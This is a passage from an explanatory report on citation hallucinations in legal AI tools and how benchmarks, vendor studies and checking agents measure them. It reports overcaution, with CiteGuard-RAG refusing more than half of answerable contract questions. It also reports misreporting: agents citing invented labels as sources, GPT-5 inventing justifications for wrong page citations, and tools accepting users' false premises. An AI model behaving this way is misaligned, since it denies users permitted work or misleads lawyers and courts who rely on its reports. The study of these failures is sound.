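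For two of the systems, most of the strict failures were formatting errors, such as the wrong kind of bracket. The two agent systems made more serious errors. In one, the researcher agent generated its own labels for legal doctrines, and the writer agent cited them as if they were documents. In the other, the model corrupted real identifiers and then accepted the errors when it reviewed the draft.

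GANDR's strict accuracy was 70.8%, 11.3 percentage points above its strongest rival's 59.5%. Both systems almost always followed the citation rule, so GANDR's lead comes from reaching the right conclusion more often. The lead amounts to a net 21 questions, 11 of them in employment law. GANDR did worse than its rival on constitutional law. With three other models in place of Nemotron, the lead shrank to between 3.2 and 6.5 points.

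Qian and colleagues attribute the lead to the Drafter's set-up and the release rule, and credit the audit with no gain in accuracy. Part of the lead may come from a difference in prompts, because the rival's prompt included a self-check list and GANDR's did not. In another experiment, they released an answer only if at least 95% of its claims passed the audit. Strict accuracy fell to 48.1%, because most drafts failed the audit and rewriting made them worse.

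Strict accuracy requires only that the conclusion be right and that the cited passages be among the search results, so an answer can meet it even if a citation doesn't support its claim. To check for support, a lawyer has to rely on the Critic's labels or read the passages.

### How good the audit is

Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 claims without seeing the Critic's verdicts. Qian and colleagues used the 131 claims on which the annotators agreed, and counted any label other than "supported" as a flag. The annotators agreed with 80% of the flags, and the audit flagged 88% of the claims they considered weak. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two rates, was 0.84.

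That is a useful warning system, but a claim it doesn't flag can still be weak. The published rates imply that the audit flagged 96 of the 131 claims, 77 of them rightly, and that 11 of the 35 claims it labelled as supported were weak. Nearly a third of its approvals were therefore wrong. The researchers deliberately drew equal numbers of claims from each of the four labels. Approvals may well be more common in ordinary use, and the audit would then miss a larger share of the weak claims.

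The specific labels are less reliable than the flags, and matched the annotators' choice only 45.8% of the time. Qian and colleagues recommend treating the labels as advisory. They also note that both annotators were collaborators on the project, and that the test could not detect claims the software dropped when it split up the answer.

One of their examples shows how a flagged claim can still reach the reader. Asked whether a co-marketing agreement dealt with intellectual property ownership, the Drafter wrote that it did not and cited clause 9. Clause 9 is about sharing revenue, so the Critic labelled the claim unsupported. The answer still passed the structural check, which covers only the five blocks. The strict citation rule would not have caught the problem either, since it tests only whether the search returned the clause.

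The unsupported claim was the answer to the question, and it may have been correct. No single clause can prove that a contract does not address a subject, and Qian and colleagues list negative claims as a known difficulty for the audit. The lawyer would have to read the whole agreement to check the claim.

### Refusing to answer

Some systems withhold an answer when they can't find support for it. *CiteGuard-RAG* (Barua, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that checks every sentence of a draft before the user sees it. Each sentence must cite a retrieved passage and resemble it in wording or meaning. If a sentence fails, the model rewrites the answer once. If the new version also fails, the system replies that the document does not contain enough information.

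A sentence passes the wording check if the cited passage contains at least 10% of its words, so a sentence of ten different words needs only one match. A false statement that customers may withdraw from a purchase of custom-made goods could pass with a citation to § 312g(2), which excludes such goods from the right of withdrawal, because both texts mention goods and withdrawal.

Barua and colleagues tested the system on their own questions about housing law, on questions about privacy policies, and on a contract-review dataset called CUAD.

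| | Housing law (150 questions) | Privacy policies (200) | Contracts (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions that it refused | 96.4% | 76.5% | 92.0% |
| Answerable questions that it refused | 1.8% | 18.7% | 56.0% |

On contracts, the system was too cautious. It refused more than half of the questions it could have answered, even though the search found the relevant clause every time. Barua and colleagues blame this partly on the task, which requires finding specific clauses rather than answering ordinary questions. On privacy policies, the system made the opposite mistake more often, answering almost a quarter of the questions it should have refused.

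On housing law, the researchers detected no unsupported claims. But they defined "unsupported" by the same checks that decided which answers to release, and they acknowledge that legal errors may remain. Without these checks, the share of correct, properly grounded answers fell from 98.3% to 8.7%. Much of that fall probably reflects missing or invalid citations, because the share of valid citations fell too, to 12.3%.

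*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) proposes a different test for refusal. The system stores Indian judgments as a network of cases, issues, rules and statutes, with links such as citing and overruling. After the model writes an answer, a program called the Verifier looks up each cited case and checks whether a later case has overruled it and whether it conflicts with another cited case. The Verifier also checks whether any cited statute has been repealed. An answer that fails goes back to the model for up to two revisions. If it still fails, the system states that it has no verified answer. If two benches of equal rank disagree, the system reports the conflict.

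CiteGuard-RAG compares a sentence with the text of its source but does not check whether the source is good law. Falkor-IRAC checks the standing of an authority, but in Bose's worked example it does not compare the answer with the words of the judgment. Falkor-IRAC could therefore accept a citation to a valid case that does not support the answer.

Bose's test was too small to show how well the system works. It covered 51 Supreme Court judgments and ten questions, seven of which timed out on an ordinary computer. Of the other three, two produced no verified answer and one produced an answer with two citations, both of which the Verifier found in the network. In a separate trial, the Verifier recognised eight real cases and rejected two invented ones. Bose did not measure how often the system refuses questions it could answer. The Verifier would also reject a real ruling missing from its collection,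 with the same warning of a possible hallucination as for an invented one.

Another weakness appears in the worked example, where a litigant asks whether he can apply for bail again after a Sessions Court has refused it. The system's answer is to apply to the High Court under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure of 1973, and the Verifier approves this with a confidence of 1.0. The system's database lists the section as unrepealed, but India replaced the entire code on 1 July 2024.

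## How often source-grounded tools are wrong

Researchers publish test scores for prototypes such as GANDR, but in early 2024 the companies selling legal research assistants published no test results, so lawyers had little except advertising to judge the products by. That spring, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale ran the first systematic test of three such products.

### The Stanford–Yale test

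The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024. They had tried only one on a tool beforehand, so they could not have picked questions they knew the tools would fail. Twenty came from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, an existing benchmark. The team wrote or adapted the other 162.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a crash? |
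| Specific to a place or time | 70 | In the Sixth Circuit, must employers accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the opinion in a named case? |

The team pasted each question into a new chat. They tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between 22 March and 22 April, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research between 23 and 27 May. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions without any search. The team instructed it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

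Graders with legal training then read every answer. They first marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A single false statement made the whole answer incorrect, but an answer that was true and covered only part of the question counted as correct. For correct answers only, the graders also checked the sources. They called an answer grounded if its citations supported the key statements, misgrounded if they did not, and ungrounded if key statements had no citation. The study combines these marks as follows:

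**accurate = correct and grounded**

**hallucinated = incorrect, or correct but misgrounded**

**incomplete = refusal, or correct but ungrounded**

The study doesn't show what share of all citations was misgrounded, because nobody graded the citations in incorrect answers. It also misses many errors of omission, since partial answers could pass. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth grader, working only from the written rules, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original result for 85.4% of them.

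| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, which takes the number from a chart in the study. With 202 questions, the hallucination rates have a sampling error alone of about 5 percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and 6 or 7 for Westlaw.

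The last column, calculated from the other three, shows that Ask Practical Law AI was wrong almost half the time when it did answer. It had the same overall hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI mainly because it gave no usable answer to most questions. Magesh and colleagues found that the answers of the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more room for false statements. If errors occurred at a constant rate per word, about 31% of Lexis+ AI answers would have contained a hallucination at 350 words, compared with the actual 21%. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so by this rough estimate, length would explain a little under half of the gap.

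The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds of questions that lawyers ask in practice.

### Real cases, wrong statements

Two of the graded answers, which the study coded simply as incorrect, each also cited a real case that did not support the answer's statement. A lawyer would have had to notice that mismatch.

The first concerns loan fraud, where a convicted borrower has to repay the bank's loss, minus the value of any property the bank got back. Westlaw's assistant said that a bank gets back part of the loan when it takes over the house that secured it, and that the Supreme Court established this in *Robers v. United States*. The Court held the opposite. It read "any part of the property" to mean the money the banks had lost, not the collateral.

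The link opened the right case on the right issue, so a glance at the first page would have reassured the lawyer. But the holding contradicts the answer, and it appears on page 642 of the reports, only three pages after the case begins. Anyone who read that far with the question in mind would have caught the mistake.

The error in the second answer, from Lexis+ AI, is harder to catch. Under the "equity clean-up" doctrine, a court of equity, which grants remedies such as injunctions, may also decide the ordinary legal issues in the same dispute. Lexis+ AI described the doctrine as a rule that shuts out anyone who has acted unfairly or in bad faith in the matter, and cited *EEOC v. Recruit U.S.A.* That rule is the "clean hands" doctrine, the only one of the two that the case discusses. A lawyer comparing the answer with the case would have found much the same idea in both, and would have caught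 the error only if she noticed that the court was defining a different term.

Westlaw's assistant stated the clean-up doctrine correctly, but then added an exception with no citation. The wording of the exception appeared in a Missouri ruling listed in the search results below the answer, but the Missouri Supreme Court had overruled that decision on this point. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool generated its text first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case with a red KeyCite flag. If so, the filter left the overruled exception in the answer and removed the link a lawyer needed to check it.

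### Search errors and reading errors

All three tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare each wrong answer with its sources and infer what caused the error. An error could have more than one cause.

| Share of hallucinated answers involving | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| An authority that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
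| A reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's errors, and Westlaw made about twice as many errors as Lexis+ AI, so multiplying each share by the tool's hallucination rate gives a fairer comparison. Poor retrieval contributed to errors in about 8% of all Lexis+ AI answers and 7% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors affected about 5% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 20% of Westlaw's. Almost all of the difference between the two products therefore came from how the model read the documents rather than how well the search found them.

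When the model misreads a case, as in *Robers*, the linked document contains the correct information, but when the search fails, none of the linked documents may contain it. Asked about the "moral wrong" doctrine, which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Reading that source more closely would not have produced the right definition. Links could therefore have exposed a larger share of Westlaw's errors than of Lexis+ AI's, if lawyers used them.

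### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's assistant. Thomson Reuters protested that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In its *AI on Trial*, product manager Emily Colbert explained that the company had not built Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions outside its practice guides. On that view, many of its refusals were correct.

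Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, replied that Thomson Reuters had not granted three requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), a report by the legal technology news site LawNext. Colbert says the company provided access in the days before publication, but Magesh and colleagues say it did so after the first version was out.

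In the researchers' own test, Westlaw's assistant had a 33% hallucination rate, about double that of Ask Practical Law AI, the product Thomson Reuters had called unsuitable. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, had earlier got a correct answer from Westlaw's assistant to a question that Ask Practical Law AI got wrong. The question falsely assumed that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, and Ask Practical Law AI had accepted that premise. Lambert had happened to try a kind of question that Westlaw's assistant handled well, since none of its errors in the study came from agreeing with the user.

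In a reply published by Thomson Reuters, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, objected that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never saw from customers. In the company's internal tests on hundreds of real research questions, accuracy was about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their 17% and 33% figures do not estimate how often lawyers see errors in daily work. Only the vendors know what customers ask. The researchers chose hard questions because those call for research, and because they wanted to test the claim that retrieval had solved the problem. A hard test is fair for that purpose. Dahn's 90% figure may also be right for ordinary questions, but the post doesn't include the questions or define accuracy, so outsiders cannot check it. Even at 90% accuracy, a lawyer who asked ten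 questions a week would get about one inaccurate answer among them.

Dahn also argued that lawyers can typically identify inaccurate answers quickly by using the listed references and KeyCite, but he offered no measurements. A lawyer would have found the *Robers* error by reading the listed reference, but not by using KeyCite, which does not compare an assistant's answer with the holding.

LexisNexis's chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucinations and that the study had taken a "wider position" on what counts as one. He said the company's promise covered linked citations, and that a missing link meant LexisNexis could not validate the citation. But Lexis+ AI cited a real case in its answer about the clean-up doctrine, and that answer was wrong.

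Pfeifer also pointed out that the tests came before an upgrade in late April 2024, and Magesh and colleagues agree that their results do not cover the newer version. LexisNexis (2024) used the study in its marketing, quoting the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated "more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI" when it gave an answer.

By the time LexisNexis introduced its Protégé assistant in January 2025, it had toned down its advertising and spoke of reducing or minimising hallucinations, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). One American lawyer had quoted the original promise to a court to explain his reliance on Lexis+ AI, and was later fined $3,500.

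### The Vals AI report of October 2025

Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published a larger comparison, *VLAIR* (2025), the following year. It tested three specialised legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and ChatGPT with web search. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 questions on American law, with model answers and sources. Vals AI dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. It collected the products' answers in the first three weeks of July 2025. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

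At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

| | Legal AI products | ChatGPT | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 78–81% | 80% | 71% |
| Weighted total | 74–78% for all four AI products | | 69% |

The lawyers' accuracy score comes from a press release by Alexi, one of the vendors tested.

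An accuracy score of 80% means that the answers earned 80% of the available points, not that 80% of them were correct. Graders gave three points for an answer with no factual errors, two for a right conclusion with minor errors or omissions, one for a right conclusion with serious flaws, and zero for a wrong answer or none. A hundred answers would score 80% if 80 were perfect and 20 earned no points, but also if 40 were perfect and 60 had minor flaws. LLRX reads the scores as meaning that roughly one in five responses contained errors, but that is the lowest share of imperfect answers that fits an 80% score. The true share could be much higher if the errors were milder.

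The comparison with lawyers also needs care, because the lawyers lost points for brevity. They scored 18% on whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations because they gave the basic rule without explaining its exceptions, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%. But the lawyers had fewer zeros overall, so they were less often completely wrong.

The lawyers also understood what a client was likely to mean. One question asked about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers recognised this as a question about selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%. Some missed the right provisions, and others answered it as a question about real estate, a mistake that links to genuine real estate statutes would not have corrected.

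ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialised legal products, but their sources scored 6 points higher for quality. That gap matters to a lawyer who wants to check the answer. When asked which states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly named two but cited only an article on the subject, so a lawyer would still have had to find the statutes. The legal products did worse on that question, and all failed to mention that Colorado had just repealed its law.

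Vals AI made the search easier than it would be in practice by telling each product which body of law to consult, such as federal case law. It also allowed no follow-up questions. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the report, told Artificial Lawyer (*Vals Legal AI Research Eval*, 2025) that the test did not include preparing research for court filings, the task in which public chatbots have caused the most trouble.

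The most important gap is that the market leaders were all missing from the list of participants, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted. Vals AI had invited the most widely used research vendors. Some had signed up for legal research in an earlier report but chose not to take part once it became a separate study. Artificial Lawyer found that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private, as the rules allowed. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will look better than the market as a whole. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

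The 2024 study and the Vals AI report offer little help to a lawyer choosing between the two largest vendors. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the 2024 study came before both Protégé and the CoCounsel product that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The Vals AI report includes neither product.

### What models cite from memory

Lawyers also use general chatbots that may answer without consulting any legal source. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each was the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025, so the results do not cover paid versions or later models. The Princeton researchers gave every model the same 92 requests to draft legal documents, modelled on real filings that cited invented authorities.

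The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and the free database CourtListener. They counted a citation as wrong if the case did not exist or if the volume and page led to a case with a different name. One model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where the reader will find *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were wrong. The rate fell to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). Newer models also included more citations in each document and chose less famous cases. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. Less famous cases may suit the argument better, but a lawyer is less likely to know them and will need longer to check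 them.

All these rates are lower bounds for citation errors because the researchers did not check whether a real, correctly named case supported the statement it was cited for. The *Robers* and clean-up answers would have passed.

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, May 2026) tested models on a much harder task. It turned each of 1,000 American judicial opinions into short research questions that a lawyer might ask. The models then had to name, from memory, the authorities the court had cited. The best of 21 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100. When the question included some of the authorities and asked for the rest, it scored 6.35.

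These are F1 scores, which also penalize a model for every case it leaves out from the court's list, so they do not mean that 93% of the citations were invented. If a court cited 20 cases and a model named five real and relevant ones, but only one was on the list, the model would score 8 out of 100 without having invented anything. The models also had to keep their answers to about 400 tokens, or roughly 300 words, which limited how much of a long list they could reproduce.

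The benchmark is more informative about how models fail. Chen and colleagues counted how many low-scoring answers named a specific case or citation instead of expressing uncertainty. The share was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5-mini. A lawyer therefore couldn't treat a specific answer as a sign that the answer was correct.

Telling the models not to guess reduced the share of low-scoring answers that named an authority from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. None of the models became noticeably better at finding the right cases.

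Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, but part of that difference comes from the scoring. When asked to spot wrong volume or page numbers, a model received 2 points out of 5 for reporting an error where there was none, and the same for spotting a real error without correcting it. A model that called every citation wrong and never supplied a correction would therefore have scored 40 out of 100. Most of the 21 models scored between 41 and 47. A few did clearly better, led by the legal model SaulLM-54B with 76.

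### Why the figures do not fit on one scale

The 6.57% figure for GPT-5.1 working from memory is the share of its citations that were wrong, while the 33% figure for Westlaw's assistant is the share of its answers that were hallucinated. The two percentages therefore don't show that GPT-5.1 was five times as reliable.

| Test | What it tested | Unit | What counts against the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
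| Magesh and colleagues | Legal research tools, spring 2024 | Whole answer | Any false statement, or a source that does not support a correct answer |
| Vals AI | Legal tools and ChatGPT with web search, July 2025 | Points per answer | Errors, omissions, weak sources, poor presentation |
| Liu, Stammbach and Henderson | Free ChatGPT models, late 2023 to late 2025 | Single citation | A case that does not exist or has a different name |
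| Chen and colleagues | Models without search, published 2026 | List of citations | Any difference from the court's own list |

The same errors produce a much higher rate when counted per document or answer than per citation or statement. If each of the eight ChatGPT models wrote one document per request, the documents contained about 11 citations on average. At an error rate of 6.57% per citation, and assuming that errors occur independently, about 53% of documents of that length would contain at least one wrong citation. By the same calculation, if a Westlaw answer made ten separate statements, a 33% chance of at least one error would correspond to about 4% per statement.

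The definitions matter just as much. The assistant's wrong answer about the made-to-measure wardrobe, which cited two real provisions but missed the exception, would get a very different result in each test:

- For Magesh and colleagues, it would be a hallucination, because the conclusion is false.
- Vals AI's graders would give it nothing for accuracy, but could award two of three points for its sources and full marks for clarity, making about 37 out of 100.
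- Against a list of the three relevant provisions, LegalCiteBench's formula would give it 80 out of 100, because both citations are on the list and only one is missing.
- The Princeton test would find no errors, because both provisions exist.

Evaluators also disagree about how to score citations to outdated law. Magesh and colleagues counted a citation to an overruled case as misgrounded, even if the case might have helped a lawyer start her research. Vals AI's scoring guide allows two of three points for sources that include superseded law.

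Comparisons within a single test are more reliable because every tool is given the same questions and judged by the same graders. In a 2024 test, Lexis+ AI made fewer errors than GPT-4 without search. In a 2025 test, ChatGPT with web search was about as accurate as three legal products but cited weaker sources. These two results don't show that legal tools lost their advantage in a year, because the products, questions and scoring all changed.

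Estimating how many wrong citations will survive a lawyer's review requires knowing what share of citations are wrong, including misgrounded ones. None of the four tests provides that figure for a research tool that lawyers can buy. Magesh and colleagues measured whole answers, Vals AI averaged points, and the other two tests examined models without a legal database.

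## What software can check in a citation

Software can find some wrong citations before a lawyer reads the document. How many it finds depends on the kind of error, because a citation contains several claims. For example, a lawyer might again cite *Estelle v. Gamble*, 429 U.S. 97, 104 (1976), on prisoners' medical care.

| Check | Question | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does a case begin on page 97 of volume 429? | Database lookup |
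| Name | Is that case *Estelle v. Gamble*? | Database lookup |
| Pincite | Is the cited material on page 104? | The opinion, with official page numbers |
| Quotation | Do any quoted words match exactly? | The opinion |
| Support | Does the passage support the sentence? | The opinion and legal judgment |
| Good law | Has a later ruling or statute displaced the rule? | Later law and legal judgment |
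| Completeness | Is a controlling authority missing? | New research and legal judgment |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a lookup is enough to expose an invented case or a wrong name, but checking pages, quotations and support requires the opinion itself. Checking a pincite may also call for judgment. Software can check a quotation from page 104 by finding the words there, but if the lawyer paraphrases the page, somebody has to decide whether it supports what she wrote.

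The assistant's wrong answer about the made-to-measure wardrobe would fail only the last check.

### LePhantomCite

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues at Princeton published a study of ChatGPT's invented citations, together with LePhantomCite, a benchmark for checks ranging from whether a cited source exists to whether it supports the statement it is cited for. The benchmark contains 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are wrong.

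The researchers took 1,000 of the excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and inserted errors into 500 of these excerpts. The other 300 excerpts are statements of holdings that language models wrote for an earlier study. The researchers checked these statements in Westlaw and found 42 correct.

Five models then worked as agents that could look up a citation in CourtListener, search that database by keyword, search the web, open an opinion, search its text, read selected lines, take notes or reason. Each agent had 30 steps per excerpt and kept a record of which citations, quotations and holdings it had marked correct, wrong or undecided. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the Opus 4.8 model and access to CourtListener and the web.

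| Error | Number in the benchmark | Example | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", from a series that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | 189 | *Boone v. Vinson* at the page where *Cinel v. Connick* begins | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | 177 | Page 511 instead of 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Inexact quotation | 167 | "exclusions" instead of "carve-outs" | 95.2% | 71.7% |
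| Misstated content | 416 | A holding with its meaning changed | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong (its precision). Claude Code found 62.8%, with a precision of 76.1%. Pincites explain part of the gap in recall. The published rates imply that, without pincites, GPT-5 would have found about 91% of the errors and Claude Code about 74%. The other four models found between 41% and 67%, and none had a precision above 29%.

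Search made a large difference. When GPT-5 had to judge the excerpts without any tools, it found only 58.2% of the errors.

The agents are probably worse at detecting non-existent citations than their perfect scores suggest. Liu and colleagues created these errors by inventing names of law reports, which a model might recognise as fake without looking anything up. The *Varghese* citation in *Mata*, which led to a different real case, was closer to the benchmark's second type of error.

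Precision, however, may be higher than reported. The agents found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". The researchers corrected the answer key, but they had reviewed only GPT-5's false alarms, and only for three of the five error types, so some of the other false alarms may also have been real errors.

A whole brief would be a harder test than the excerpts, which contain a median of two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. Even with the short excerpts, GPT-5 ran out of steps on 29.5% of them. There appear to be no published results on LePhantomCite for models newer than Opus 4.8.

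### Missing cases and page numbers

An agent can check a citation only against sources it can open. The test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find, many of which had identifiers used only by Westlaw or Lexis. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these citations as wrong, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%.

The better agents looked elsewhere before deciding. When GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, in CourtListener, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case under the same number. Claude Code often searched for the opinion by its content instead. Searching by content can confirm that a case exists, but not that the Westlaw number is right.

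Free copies of opinions also often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers. In an earlier summary of their project, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught 18.2% of wrong pincites, and they blamed this on access to information rather than the model's ability. In their final paper, the figure is 52.8%. Access seems to explain only some of the misses, because just 19.9% of the opinions the agents retrieved lacked usable text or page numbers. With the same tools, Qwen3.6-27B caught 51% of wrong pincites and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19%.

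Access to case law also determines who can check a citation. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services may bill up to $100 for a search. People who represent themselves are therefore the least able to check what a chatbot gives them. In Canada, the free database CanLII covers courts in every jurisdiction, and a tribunal in Ontario has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search". But CanLII does not allow AI agents, so a person has to run that search.

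### When the software has the right page

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave the models the text of the cited page, so access to the source was not a problem. Verma took real citations from American court opinions and briefs, changed either the case or only the page number, and asked the models whether the source supported the sentence citing it. The test covered 14 model configurations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

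The models caught at least 93% of the citations that had been replaced with an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning caught 60% of the wrong pages in opinions and 82% in briefs, but wrongly flagged 13% and 14% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 4% and 5% of the valid citations, but caught 37% and 54% of the wrong pages.

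Some of the altered citations may still have been valid, because a nearby page can support the same point. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. That uncertainty is too small to explain why most models missed about half of the wrong page citations to opinions.

In one example, a brief quotes a court as saying that statements "must be analyzed in context". The quote is on page 364, but Verma changed the citation to page 371, which discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and justified this with a sentence that isn't on the page. It invented justifications like this for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A lawyer who read only the justification would have had no reason to doubt it.

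GPT-5 missed some citations to the wrong page. Among those that included a quotation, 92% quoted words that were not on the cited page. A text search could have caught most of these errors if it allowed for the brackets and ellipses lawyers add to quotations. Verma instead told the models to check the quotation and the exact page. With that instruction, the share of wrong pages in opinions that GPT-5.4 with reasoning caught rose from 60% to 73%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 13% to 20%.

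Models do much better when they have the whole opinion and only need to decide whether it supports a statement. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short statements about decisions by New York's highest court. The best, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, classified 97% correctly. It may have had an advantage because the researchers also used it to build the dataset.

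On average, the seven models accepted 4.3% of the statements that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it did not address. Such a checker would therefore have had a good chance of catching the Westlaw assistant's answer about *Robers*, since the Supreme Court had held the opposite. It would be less reliable on an answer that added a plausible detail the court never mentioned. The models were also weaker at detecting statements that attributed the majority's holding to a dissenting judge, or the reverse.

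Some of the counted errors are debatable. One decision mentions a violation of section 600(2)(a) of the Vehicle and Traffic Law without describing the offence, so the answer key marks the description "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident" as unsupported. That is the offence the section covers, and many lawyers would accept the citation.

### How many flags would be right in a real brief

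About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, which is far more than a lawyer should expect in a carefully prepared brief. When errors are rarer, an agent has fewer to find and more correct citations it could flag by mistake, so its precision falls.

About 25 of every 100 citations in the benchmark are wrong. As a rough estimate from the benchmark's results, GPT-5 would find about 21 of these, but its precision is 40.8%, so it would also flag about 30 of the 75 correct citations, or 40%. Claude Code would find about 15 of the wrong citations and flag about 5 of the correct ones, or 6%.

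Applied to a brief with 40 citations, two of them wrong, those rates give approximately the following:

| | Errors caught, out of 2 | False alarms, out of 38 correct citations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 2 to 3 | 1 in 3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | 15 | 1 in 10 |

GPT-5 would give a lawyer about 17 flags to check, containing about 1.7 errors, twice the 0.85 she could expect to find in 17 random citations. Claude Code would give her about four flags containing 1.3 errors, compared with 0.2 in four random citations. Its flags are therefore a much better guide to where to look first. But if she checked only those flags, about 0.7 errors would remain in the brief, compared with 0.3 if she checked all of GPT-5's.

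These figures are approximate because the benchmark counts segments of text rather than citations. The case reference, the quotation and the stated holding can each be a separate segment, so an agent may raise several false alarms about one citation. The figures also depend on the mix of errors. More than a third of the errors in the benchmark are misstated content, and an agent would do much worse on a brief whose errors were mostly wrong page numbers.

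### Citators and brief checkers

CourtListener does not record whether a case is still good law, so an agent that relies on it cannot easily check this. Lawyers check with a citator. At the established services, editors read each later ruling and label it as overruling, criticising or distinguishing the case (finding that it does not apply because the facts differ). LexisNexis's *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research* describes a 29-step process that attorney-editors carry out.

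The services that track how later rulings treat a case often disagree. In 2018, the law librarian Paul Hellyer examined 357 instances in which at least one of Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite had labelled a later ruling's treatment of a case negative. All three labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of them, LLRX's *Is it a "Good" Case?* (2019) reports. By Hellyer's reading, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two-thirds. His sample began with 73 decisions that one federal appeals court issued in January 1984, so the rates may differ for other courts and for today's versions of the services.

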